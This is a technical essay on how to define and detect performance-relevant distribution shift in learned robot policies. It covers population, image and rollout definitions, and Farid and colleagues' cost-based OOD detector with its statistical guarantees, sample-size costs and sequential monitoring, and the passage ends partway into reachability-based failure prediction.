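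It can be hard to define an error for a robot policy. Several manoeuvres may take the obstacle drone safely past the cylinders, so there is no single correct answer Ω(x) to compare with its choice. An engineer could accept any output within some tolerance, as Dario and colleagues did with their 70% overlap. But then someone has to choose the tolerance, much as someone had to choose how bright an image must be to count as OOD.

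The right tolerance depends on what the robot does with the output. Valentin and colleagues point out that a landing system often has to locate the runway from several kilometres away, when it may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance, placing the runway's corners more than two pixels off can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of approach. Small errors can also add up, as they did for the quadrotor in the forest. A monitor that compared each command separately with the pilot's might have accepted every one until the drone was heading straight for a tree.

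## Defining shift by closed-loop task performance

Sinha and colleagues compare two mistakes by a delivery drone. In one, its vision network fails to detect a distant bird of a breed that was not in its training data. In the other, it fails to detect a nearby tree. The drone is much more likely to hit the tree. Speed also matters, because a fast drone may have no room left to turn after its network misses an obstacle in just one image.

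Self-driving cars have the same problem when they predict where other people will go. Bajcsy, in *System-Level Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, shows two predictions that are wrong by the same amount, only one of which leads to a failure. The slides measure the harm done by such an error as regret:

regret = best reward the robot could have earned, given what people actually did − reward it earned

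Regret is high if the car should have slowed down, but low if it would have driven the same way with a perfect prediction, however wrong the actual prediction was.

### What Sinha and colleagues propose

Sinha and colleagues separate two questions about a learned model. The first is whether a distributional shift has occurred, which matters for averages such as a pedestrian detector's expected error in a new country. The second, about functional uncertainty, is which inputs this particular model can be trusted on. A shift makes unreliable outputs more likely, but rare inputs can cause them even when no shift has occurred.

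Functional uncertainty resembles the model scope of Guérin and colleagues, but Sinha and colleagues leave open what counts as a good answer. The measure of a good answer can be general, such as how close the model's probabilities are to the true ones, or specific to the robot, such as how well the drone lands.

They argue that roboticists should care about the competence of the whole robot, and they draw research questions from this. The first is whether a monitor can use all of the robot's sensors, not only the learned model's inputs, to detect before a failure that the robot will perform poorly. Measuring the model's uncertainty is a start, but it doesn't separate the bird from the tree. The monitor also has to work out how an error would affect the robot's later decisions.

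The second question is how to design a robot that acts sensibly once a monitor detects trouble. A program that sorts photographs can return no answer, but a drone in flight always has to do something. It could land, but it may have to choose a landing place with limited sensing, and it must avoid busy roads. One missed detection may be tolerable, so the designer also needs to know how many in a row will cause a failure, and how to predict this in time.

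Sinha and colleagues still use OOD to mean test data from a different distribution, whether or not the robot does worse. Their system-level view is advice about what to monitor, not a new definition. Definitions based on task performance come from other papers, one of them a year older, which apply this criterion to different things.

### Judging a population of environments

Farid and colleagues judge a whole population of environments. An environment, for them, is everything outside the robot that affects a rollout, such as the positions of the cylinders, the wind, or the mug that an arm has to lift. Let D be the distribution of environments in training and D′ the distribution the robot meets now. If C_E(π) is the cost of policy π in environment E, the expected cost in training is

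C_D(π) = average of C_E(π) over environments E drawn from D

and C_D′(π) is the same average over D′. The new environments are OOD if

C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

and within-distribution if C_D′(π) ≤ C_D(π). I will be calling this the population definition.

Their paper starts from the ordinary meaning of OOD, environments drawn from a different distribution, and narrows it to differences that worsen the robot's task performance. If a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, they argue, a detector should stay silent when the colours change but go off when the obstacles become denser in a way that affects the drone's flights. Easier environments also count as in-distribution under this definition, even if the robot never trained on anything like them.

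The definition refers to the true averages, but nobody knows either one exactly, so Farid and colleagues estimate them with a statistical test on the costs of a few new rollouts.

### Judging an image

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, judge each camera image by where the robot was when it took the image. Their main example is a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

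The definition starts from a set O of failure states, here all positions off the runway. Let ζ(x, τ) be the state that the aircraft reaches after τ seconds if it starts in state x and follows its policy. Then

x is unsafe if ζ(x, τ) is in O for some τ between 0 and T

and an image is anomalous if the camera took it in an unsafe state. Gupta and colleagues set T to 8 seconds and find the unsafe states with a calculation in a flight simulator. An aircraft that would leave the runway after 9 seconds therefore still counts as safe.

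This definition labels some images differently from one based on the network's errors. Gupta and colleagues also labelled an image as anomalous whenever the network's estimates were wrong by more than a threshold. From one starting state, the errors exceeded the threshold but the aircraft stayed on the runway. From another, the errors were below the threshold, but they added up and the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold did not resolve the mismatch.

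The image definition is hard to apply near the boundary between states from which the aircraft recovers and states from which it doesn't, because the view barely changes across it. Gupta and colleagues show two nearly identical images from opposite sides of the boundary, one anomalous and the other normal. In principle, the same image could need both labels, because the label belongs to the robot's state and the image is only evidence of that state. For example, the obstacle drone's depth image does not show wind, so the same image may come before a safe flight in still air and before a crash in a strong wind.

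Some states are unsafe even if the network's estimates are perfect. For example, an aircraft at the edge of the runway and pointing outward will leave the runway if its speed stays constant. Regret would be zero because no steering command would have done better, but the picture still counts as anomalous under the image definition. That label is right for a monitor that can stop the aircraft but misleading for an engineer looking for the network's mistakes.

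### Judging a rollout in progress

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues build a detector that predicts failure during a rollout. At step t, it uses the observations and planned actions so far to predict whether the policy would fail to complete the task within the deadline of T steps if it kept controlling the robot. They build the detector from successful rollouts alone.

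Failure here means not finishing the task, whereas for Gupta and colleagues it means entering a forbidden state. An arm that freezes above the table with a block in its gripper has entered no forbidden state, but it fails the task once the deadline passes. The obstacle drone could fail either by hitting a cylinder or by hovering in front of one until time runs out.

Defining shift by whether the policy would fail causes two problems. First, policies of this type choose their actions partly at random, so the same moment can lead to success on one run and failure on another, and the rollout only has a probability of failing. Second, if the robot stops after an alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

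Römer and colleagues use OOD only for unfamiliar observations, which are one of their detector's two warning signs, and for conditions they changed on purpose, such as blocks of a different size. They sort their rollouts by whether the conditions were familiar and whether the robot succeeded, which gives the same four cases as OpenVLA's rollouts with and without the black rectangle. They argue that a good detector should score failures in familiar conditions higher than successes in unfamiliar ones.

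The table sets the three definitions side by side.

| | Population definition | Image definition | Rollout definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Farid and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Römer and colleagues |
| What it judges | A set of environments | An image, by the state it comes from | A rollout at a given step |
| Criterion | Expected cost is higher than in training | Policy leads to a failure state within the time limit | Policy would not complete the task by the deadline |
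| Name for such a case | OOD | System-level anomaly | Failure |
| Comparison with training | Yes | No | No |

### One drone in five kinds of rooms

An invented example shows how the definitions can give different results. Suppose a drone's cost is 1 if it crashes and 0 if it reaches the other side of the room. In training it crashes in 10% of the rooms, so its expected cost is 0.10. It then flies in four new sets of rooms.

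| Rooms | Expected cost | Population definition | Crashes in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.10 | Within-distribution | 10 |
| New wall colours | 0.10 | Within-distribution | 10 |
| Fewer obstacles | 0.04 | Within-distribution | 4 |
| Wind | 0.35 | OOD | 35 |
| Half easy rooms (0.00), half hard rooms (0.20) | 0.10 | Within-distribution | 10 |

A novelty detector might well flag the new colours and emptier rooms but miss the wind. Under the population definition, only the wind counts as a shift, and a pilot would probably agree.

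The image and rollout definitions classify individual images and flights, not sets of flights. Each of the 10 crashes in the training rooms is a failure, and the images from the seconds before it are anomalous, even though the conditions have not changed. The 4 crashes in the emptier rooms are also failures preceded by anomalous images. In the wind, 65 of the 100 flights do not crash and should raise no alarm. A detector that correctly reports "OOD" under the population definition is therefore wrong about those 65 flights if someone reads its output as a prediction that each flight will crash.

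In the last row, the hard rooms are twice as dangerous as the training rooms, but the easy rooms cancel them out in the average. If the owner flies the drone only in the hard rooms, the expected cost is 0.20 and the conditions are OOD. Whether a hard room is part of an OOD set therefore depends on which other rooms someone groups with it.

Familiar conditions can also be OOD. If half of the drone's training rooms were easy and half were hard, a customer whose building has only hard rooms would have OOD conditions, though the drone has seen hundreds of rooms like them. Sinha and colleagues describe a household version of this, in which engineers train a robot for the best average performance across ten chores. The robot reaches that average by getting better at loading dishwashers and worse at sweeping. A user who mostly asks for sweeping will find that it performs poorly, despite its good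 average in the lab.

### What an average hides in practice

Averages can also hide changes in individual rollouts. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a household robot policy, GR00T N1.5, on four simulated kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls. They ran 80 rollouts under normal conditions, then repeated each one with the same kitchen, objects and random seed, changing one thing at a time. They fixed the seed because the policy's random choices otherwise gave different actions from the same starting point.

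The policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 normal rollouts. The change in the success rate depends only on the number of successes that turned into failures minus the number of failures that turned into successes, so the two offset each other. The table shows four of the twelve changes tested.

| Change | Successes lost | Successes gained | Outcomes changed | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera turned by up to 2° | 4 | 4 | 8 | 59 |
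| Lights dimmed to 60% | 5 | 7 | 12 | 61 |
| Lights dimmed to 40% | 10 | 8 | 18 | 57 |
| Strongest blur | 59 | 0 | 59 | 0 |

With the slightly turned camera, the success rate did not change, although a tenth of the rollouts had a different outcome. Under the population definition this shift is benign, assuming the measured rates are the true ones. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the gained successes as a sign that the disturbance helps. Many of these rollouts may have been so close to the boundary between success and failure that any small change could alter the outcome. If so, the population definition correctly leaves these changes out, since the camera angle made the robot no less reliable overall.

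Reporting only the average is harder to justify when the harm is concentrated in one group of tasks. When the robot's base started well away from its usual position, the success rate fell by 26 percentage points on average, but by 55 points for rinsing the sink and 5 points for putting a pan in to soak. The average understates the loss for someone who owns the robot to rinse sinks.

One remedy is to split the population and judge each task or type of room separately, but somebody has to choose the groups and may miss the division that matters. Each group also contains fewer rollouts, which makes its expected cost harder to estimate. If the splitting continues until each group is a single rollout, there are no averages left to compare, only the question of whether that rollout fails.

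### The label depends on the policy, the task and the cost

All three definitions label a combination of conditions and robot. The moved camera that ruined π0's performance, for instance, did much less harm to the version Zhang and colleagues had trained differently. The task matters as well. New wall colours are harmless to a drone that only has to cross the room, but might make the same drone fail if it had to land on a red mat.

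Retraining can therefore make an anomalous image normal even if the environment stays the same. Gupta and colleagues trained the aircraft's network further on the anomalous images. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway with the original network but stayed on it with the retrained one, so the image from that state is anomalous for the first network and normal for the second. They call these results preliminary, but the point follows from the definition alone.

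Changing the cost function can even reverse a label. The obstacle drone's cost, max(0, 1 − d/D), depends on the safety distance D (here a length, not the training distribution). Farid and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several safety distances from 100 mm to 1,000 mm. A single policy might instead always pass obstacles at 400 mm in training but, in some new set of courses, pass them at 100 mm half of the time and at 1,000 mm the other half.

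| Safety distance | Cost in training | Expected cost in new courses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 0 | 0.33 | OOD |
| 1,000 mm | 0.60 | 0.45 | Within-distribution |

The flights are the same in both rows. With the short safety distance, passing at 400 mm is perfect and passing at 100 mm is a serious near miss. With the long safety distance, 400 mm is already bad, and the many wide passes outweigh the close ones. So an engineer who chooses the cost function also decides, perhaps without noticing, what counts as OOD.

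Unlike the other definitions, the population definition compares each policy with its own training cost. Suppose policy A has an expected cost of 0.10 in training and 0.20 in a new building, while policy B has 0.30 in both. The building is OOD for A and within-distribution for B, although A is safer there. "Within-distribution" means only that the robot does no worse than it did in training, so a robot that did badly in training may still do badly.

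### Whether this only renames failure

An obvious objection is that these definitions apply a term about distributions to failure, which already has a name. Wibowo and colleagues provide the strongest support for this objection. Their definition holds the policy's parameters fixed, so retraining can change how well the robot copes with a shift but cannot make the shift appear or disappear. On this view, a definition that lets a software update change the same windy room from OOD to within-distribution mixes up a fact about the room with a fact about the robot.

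The objection is mostly correct about the image and rollout definitions, because they classify each case by whether it ends badly, without reference to a distribution. But Gupta and colleagues call their cases anomalies, and Römer and colleagues call theirs failures, so the objection applies only to someone who would relabel them as OOD.

It does not work so well against the population definition. For a binary cost, let F be the set of environments in which the policy fails. The expected cost is then the probability of meeting an environment in F, and the new conditions are OOD if

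P_D′(F) > P_D(F)

The policy determines F, and the distributions determine how often the robot ends up in it. Failure alone does not make a population OOD. The drone that crashes in 10% of its training rooms is still within-distribution, and would be even if it crashed in 90% of them. If D′ were equal to D, the two probabilities would be equal, so a higher expected cost proves that the distribution of environments has changed. Every population that is OOD in this sense is therefore shifted in the ordinary sense, but many shifted populations are not OOD.

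That proof assumes that the robot hasn't changed. If a motor wears out, or an update rounds the network's numbers too coarsely, the cost can rise in the same rooms. Farid and colleagues' environment covers only things outside the robot, so their definition would wrongly attribute the increase to the rooms. Wibowo and colleagues would locate the change in the dynamics or in the policy implementation, which an engineer would want to know.

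The formula also explains why a large shift can leave performance unchanged. Performance depends only on the total probability of F, so the distribution can change among the environments where the policy succeeds without affecting it. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same argument about models that predict from tables of data. On four datasets, including credit defaults and hospital readmissions, five standard shift detectors distinguished old data from new with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the model's accuracy changed by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm.

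I think the objection is still right about the wording. "Within-distribution" is a poor description of rooms with fewer obstacles, because their distribution really is different. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this by calling every such change a shift and dividing shifts into harmful and benign ones. They argue that this division matters more for raising alarms than the one between covariate and label shift. In one of their examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, which is a big label shift, but a model that separates the two classes well still works.

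Their definition also adds a tolerance. In the notation used here, a shift is harmful if

C_D′(π) > C_D(π) + ε

where ε is the largest increase that the user will accept. Farid and colleagues have no tolerance, so one extra crash in a thousand flights would formally make the drone's rooms OOD. With ε = 0.05, the drone's rooms would need an expected cost above 0.15. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%, whatever it was in training. A fixed limit on the expected cost of 0.25 would flag policy B in the new building and leave policy A alone, which seems a better guide to which robot to worry about. It would also flag policy B in training, before anything had shifted.

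The term "harmful shift" is still used, for example in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which also looks for an excessive loss of performance. Robotics has no settled usage. In *VLA-Scope* (2026), which monitors OpenVLA, some classifiers detect that the initial input has shifted and identify which of seven known disturbances is responsible, while a separate predictor estimates the risk that the rollout will fail. For example, an operator who learns that the camera has moved but the arm will probably still succeed can let it finish the job before fixing the camera.

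## Detecting shift from the costs a robot incurs

The population definition compares two unknown averages, the policy's expected cost in training and its expected cost now. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022) built a detector around this comparison in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. The robot attempts its task a few times in the new conditions, and the detector checks whether the costs are higher than would be plausible if the robot were doing no worse than in training. An extended version by Farid and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, adds grasping experiments with a real arm and a verdict for conditions in which the robot does at least as well as in training.

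### A bound on the training cost

Farid and colleagues compare the new costs with an upper bound on the policy's expected cost over the whole training distribution. The average cost on the training environments would be a poor choice, because training adjusts the policy to do well on those environments. They calculate the bound with PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which works with probability distributions over policies.

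The engineer chooses a first distribution P₀, the prior, before looking at the training environments. Training turns it into a second distribution P, the posterior, which favours policies that did well. Farid and colleagues draw one policy π at random from P and keep it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost C_D(π) is no higher than

C̄ = C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

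Here C_S(π) is the policy's average cost on the m training environments, and D₂ measures how far training has moved P from P₀. The bound is loose if training moved P far from P₀ or used few environments. Older bounds of this kind cover only the average over all policies in P, so a robot in a new building would have to try many policies before anyone could compare its average cost with the bound.

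For the mug-lifting arm, Farid and colleagues kept D₂ small by not training the network's weights. The network takes in ten extra numbers along with the depth image, and training adjusted only the distribution of those numbers. With 500 mug shapes and δ = 0.01, they report a bound of 0.10. The formula above can't give a value that low, because with 500 environments √R is at least 0.14 even if training never changes the distribution. The reported bound probably comes from a tighter inequality earlier in their proof, which the last step loosens to get a simpler formula.

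An easier option for engineers with plenty of environments is to test the finished policy on ones not used in training. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with 1,000 held-out examples in one simulation and get an upper bound about 0.025 above the measured error. Farid and colleagues estimated their drone's true expected cost at 0.149 by running it through 50,000 extra simulated courses. Those runs alone would have given a 99% bound less than 0.01 above the estimate, whereas √R is at least 0.033 with the 10,000 courses they used for the PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are scarce, because the same ones can be used for both training and the bound.

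### From rollouts to a verdict

The robot next attempts its task in n new environments. Let C_S′(π) be its average cost there, and let τ be the amount by which this average exceeds the training bound:

τ = max(C_S′(π) − C̄, 0)

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. Applied here, it limits the p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this high if the robot's expected cost is no higher than in training:

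p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

The detector returns OOD if the right-hand side is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose the bound is 0.10, as for the mugs, and the arm fails 5 of 10 attempts. Then τ = 0.4, and exp(−2 · 10 · 0.16) is 0.041, so the verdict is OOD. With 4 failures, τ = 0.3 and the result is 0.165, which is not enough evidence for that verdict.

The second version of the detector calculates a lower limit on the increase in expected cost:

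ΔC = C_S′(π) − γ − C̄, where γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, the true increase is at least ΔC, so the detector returns OOD if ΔC is positive. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the confidence is 95%, and for ten rollouts γ is 0.401. Five failures then give ΔC = 0.5 − 0.401 − 0.1 = −0.001, which is just too low for the detector to return OOD.

| Failures in 10 rollouts | Limit on the p-value | Verdict at the 5% level | ΔC | Verdict from ΔC |
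|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.449 | unknown | −0.201 | unknown |
| 4 | 0.165 | unknown | −0.101 | unknown |
| 5 | 0.041 | OOD | −0.001 | unknown |
| 6 | 0.007 | OOD | 0.099 | OOD |

The p-value test and the ΔC test are the same test with different thresholds. ΔC is positive exactly when the upper bound on the p-value is below δ′, which is 4% here. The other 1% of the ΔC test's 5% covers the chance that the training bound is wrong. The p-value test uses the full 5% as its threshold and doesn't count that chance.

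Both versions can also return "within-distribution", meaning the robot's expected cost is no higher than in training. They do so when the average cost in the new environments is clearly below a lower bound on the training cost, C_S(π) − √R. This is nearly impossible with a good policy. For example, if the upper bound is 0.10, the lower bound is less than 0.10, and the arm would need at least 150 rollouts without failure to get this result at the 5% level.

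If neither verdict, OOD or within-distribution, applies, the detector returns "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that it can never return both verdicts at once. When conditions are unchanged, the expected cost is exactly what it was in training, and the theorem limits each verdict to at most 5% of test sets, so at least 90% come back as "unknown".

### What the guarantee covers

With the settings above, the second version has at most a 5% chance of returning OOD if the robot is doing no worse than in training. There is a matching limit on the chance of returning "within-distribution" when the robot is doing worse. These limits require only that the costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the training and test environments are independent draws from their own distributions. They hold for any robot dynamics, sensors or kind of shift.

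Farid and colleagues write that when the detector returns OOD, the environments may be within-distribution with a probability of at most δ + δ′. The theorem doesn't show this, because the chance that an OOD verdict is wrong also depends on how common harmful conditions are. Suppose a company tests its arm in 1,000 buildings, and the arm does worse than in training in 100 of them. Even if the training bound is correct, the guarantee permits wrong OOD verdicts in 4% of the other 900, or 36 buildings. If ten rollouts per building catch 12 of the 100 harmful cases, 36 of the 48 OOD verdicts could be wrong. If the training bound is too low, it is too low in all 1,000 buildings, because the company trained the policy only once.

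Farid and colleagues also define a false negative more narrowly than a miss in the sense used so far. They count only the cases in which the detector returns "within-distribution" although the robot is doing worse. If it returns "unknown" and the owner keeps the robot running, the robot goes on failing, but this doesn't count as an error under the guarantee. A detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both limits, so the limits are no evidence that the detector is useful. That evidence has to come from the experiments.

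### Mugs, bowls, cylinders and wind

The arm learned to grasp mugs placed anywhere within a 10 cm square. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps, and the verdict became OOD at 40 cm in simulation but only at 50 cm on the real arm, which was tested with ten mugs per step. Both versions of the detector returned OOD at 50 cm, so by the table's arithmetic at least six of those ten grasps must have failed. Four failures in ten at a smaller size would not have been enough for an OOD verdict.

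When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector flagged a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. With a bound of 0.10, three attempts can be enough only if all three fail, so the bowls were a drastic change for this policy. The detector did not flag new mugs of the familiar kind.

The drone's training courses had nine cylinders and at least one gap wide enough to fly through. In simulation, Farid and colleagues varied the number of cylinders and the size of the gaps, and drew 2,000 test sets of ten courses at each level of difficulty. Neither version ever returned "OOD" for a level no harder than training, or "within-distribution" for a harder one. Most results for levels close to the training difficulty were "unknown".

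Users can make the detector more sensitive by allowing more wrong OOD verdicts. With ten rollouts and a 5% limit on these errors, the average cost has to exceed the training bound by 0.40 for an OOD verdict. The margin drops to 0.22 at a 40% limit and 0.08 at a 90% limit. Farid and colleagues suggest combining the 90% limit with a strict 10% limit on wrong within-distribution verdicts when mistaking harmful conditions for safe ones would be dangerous, though an OOD verdict is then only weak evidence of a shift.

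They also compared their detector with two methods that use only the network's output, maximum softmax probability and the similar MaxLogit. In the benign case with four randomly placed cylinders, these two methods flagged nearly every test set, while the cost-based detector flagged almost none. Both exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate even on new courses drawn from the training distribution.

The cost-based detector clearly does better on harmless changes, partly because it seldom returns OOD. A detector that needs a margin of 0.40 won't flag harmless changes, but it will also miss small harmful ones. On courses only slightly harder than training, the two output-based methods flagged a larger share of the test sets. Farid and colleagues didn't adjust the methods to the same false-alarm rate before comparing them, so the experiment doesn't show which one best separates harmful from harmless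 changes.

The real drone flew ten courses in each condition, with a safety distance of 300 mm. Courses with fewer cylinders raised no alarm, and neither did the move from simulation to the real drone in still air. With the fan at full strength, both versions returned OOD. A method that uses only the network's output could not have detected the wind. At lower wind speeds, the evidence increased with the wind but was not enough for a detection.

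The detector performed worse on the courses with narrower gaps. After ten flights, the limit on the p-value was 0.19 and ΔC was −0.11, so it returned a verdict of "unknown". These values imply that the drone's average cost was about 0.29 above the training bound, a large increase for a cost that cannot exceed 1. If the average had stayed the same, about twenty flights would have been enough to detect the shift.

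### The price in rollouts

Rearranging the p-value limit gives the number of rollouts needed for an OOD verdict at level α:

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2τ²)

The table uses the 5% level and a training bound of 0.10.

| Average cost in the new conditions | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 38 |
| 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.15 | 600 |

Halving the excess over the bound quadruples the number of rollouts needed. Detecting a rise in an arm's failure rate from 0.10 to 0.15 takes 600 rollouts, 90 of them failures, if the observed average matches the true one. But an arm whose true failure rate is 0.15 will have a lower observed average about half the time, and it would need about 930 rollouts for an 80% chance of an OOD verdict.

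The test needs so many rollouts partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible pattern of costs. When each rollout either succeeds or fails, the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. An arm with a true failure rate of 0.10 has only a 0.013 probability of failing four or more times in ten. That is low enough for an OOD verdict, but Hoeffding's bound of 0.165 is not. For an average of 0.15, an exact test needs about 140 rollouts instead of 600. This calculation doesn't work for graded costs like the drone's, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds based on the observed variation are also much tighter than Hoeffding's and detect harmful shifts sooner.

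Better statistics can't remove the gap between the training bound and the true training cost. If the bound is 10% but the arm failed only 3% of its training attempts, the failure rate could triple to 9% and the detector would still have no basis for returning OOD, however many rollouts it used.

The need for many trials is not specific to this detector. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Researchers seldom run that many.

 

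*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) puts the typical number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting, which is low because a person has to reset the scene after each trial. From 38 successes in 50 trials, *Physical AI* can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 64%.

Several methods reduce the number of trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* introduces a test that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which cuts the trials needed to compare two policies by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a reduction of 25% to 35% in simulation, or 500 to 700 runs out of 2,000. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated rollouts with a few real ones and reduces the work on hardware by 20% to 25%. Reductions of this size are useful in a laboratory,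 but they would still leave about 400 of the 600 rollouts in the last row of the table.

### Checking after every rollout

Farid and colleagues' guarantee holds for one test on a set of rollouts whose size is fixed in advance. A robot's owner would rather check the costs after every rollout, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate this with simulated data and a conventional statistical bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as the data came in, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. This problem may also affect the results with bowls, because Farid and colleagues plotted the evidence after each grasp and read off how many grasps it took to detect the shift.

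Dividing the 5% among the repeated tests makes them much less sensitive. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a lower bound on the current error that is valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus the tolerance ε. If the shift is harmless, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most the chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts.

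Their test also works while conditions keep changing, but it then tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose a drone crashes in 10% of its first 300 flights, then in 35% once the wind picks up. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test has nothing to detect until the average since the start crosses 0.15, which takes 75 windy flights and about 26 more crashes.

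Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. At a level of 5%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 steps, so a drone could be grounded needlessly once every 20 flights on average. An owner who wants an average of at least 1,000 flights between false alarms has to set the level to 0.1%, and real problems then take longer to detect.

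*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a newer method that needs fewer true answers from people. A second model supplies answers for most inputs, and a small number of true answers corrects its bias. In one experiment, the monitor received one true answer and 15 unlabelled images per step while the images gradually became noisier. The average error crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came about 160 steps later, compared with about 200 for a monitor that used only the true answers. The test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Applying the method to robots remains future work.

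An image classifier's owner has to pay someone to check whether an answer was right, whereas a robot can often measure its own cost without that expense, as the drone does with its depth sensor. However, the robot may have to crash before it can measure the cost.

Some tasks give a reward at every step, so a monitor gets much more data per rollout. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Greenberg and Mannor test for a drop in these rewards, for example after a change in the length of a simulated pendulum. Rewards within a rollout are correlated and are noisier in some parts than in others, so they first measured these patterns over 3,000 ordinary pendulum rollouts. Farid and colleagues describe the test as optimal in certain settings, but note that it lacks the kind of statistical guarantees their own method has.

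An alarm from any of these tests doesn't show what has changed. *WATCH* (2025) adds a second test of the inputs alone. If the main test raises an alarm but the inputs look normal, the method attributes the problem to a concept shift. The wind in the drone example would appear this way.

### Having to fail first

The detector's main weakness is that it can measure a cost only after the robot has incurred it. The invented drone crashes in 10% of its training rooms and 35% of the windy ones. Even if the training bound were exactly 0.10, the p-value test would need 24 flights at the windy-room rate, including about eight crashes. The exact calculation would still need about eleven flights, including about four crashes.

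A graded cost reduces the problem because near misses count too. With a safety distance of 300 mm, a drone that passes 150 mm from a cylinder on every flight has an average cost of 0.5 without ever touching one. For this reason, the real drone's OOD verdict in the wind didn't depend on crashes. Lifting a mug either succeeds or fails, but dropping one does little damage. This kind of detector therefore suits tasks in which failures are minor or the cost rises well before an accident. It can also help the owner of many robots, who can pool their rollouts and withdraw a policy from a type of building where it does badly.

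Even then, the verdict applies to the conditions as a whole. The owner can use it to decide to stop flying in this building, but a drone in mid-air can't use it to detect that it is about to hit something.

Some tests estimate the cost instead of observing it. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors, and raise an alarm when the share of inputs with a high predicted error rises too far. The second model does not have to be very accurate. On four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet it identified between 40% and 90% of the large ones, and usually fewer than a quarter of its picks were wrong.

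The limit on false alarms then depends on the assumption that inputs with a small error but a high predicted error don't become more common after the shift. A user can't check this without the true answers, but Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models instead. They draw many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and record the largest share of inputs on which any one version disagrees with the original model. If this share is much higher than it was on familiar data, they conclude the model has deteriorated. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

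Both methods look only at the inputs, so neither would have noticed the fan. The cost-based detector caught the wind because it measured how close the drone actually came to the cylinders. Farid and colleagues nevertheless call predicted costs a promising next step, since a robot could then avoid some of the failures. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2023) took a step in that direction with a monitor that checks a self-driving car's predictions for harmful errors while the car is driving.

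## Predicting failure from simulated failures

The cost-based detector can give a result only after the robot has failed, or nearly failed, several times. A simulated robot can fail thousands of times without damaging anything, and engineers can use those failures to train a predictor before they deploy the robot. Gupta and colleagues did this with their simulated Cessna, which taxies by estimating its position from a wing camera. They wanted a program that predicts from one camera image whether the aircraft will leave the runway if its policy keeps steering.

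### Starting states that lead off the runway

The obvious way to find failures is to start the aircraft in many positions and see which runs fail. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), which extends the taxiing work, estimates that a million six-second runs would take about 70 days.

Gupta and colleagues instead used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) had adapted it to robots that steer by camera. The method calculates the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all starting states from which the robot, following its policy, enters a failure state within the time limit. For the aircraft, a state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position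 along the runway and its heading.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, counted as negative once the aircraft is off it. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the aircraft reaches between time t and the limit T:

V(x, t) = min of l(ζ(x, τ)) over all τ from t to T

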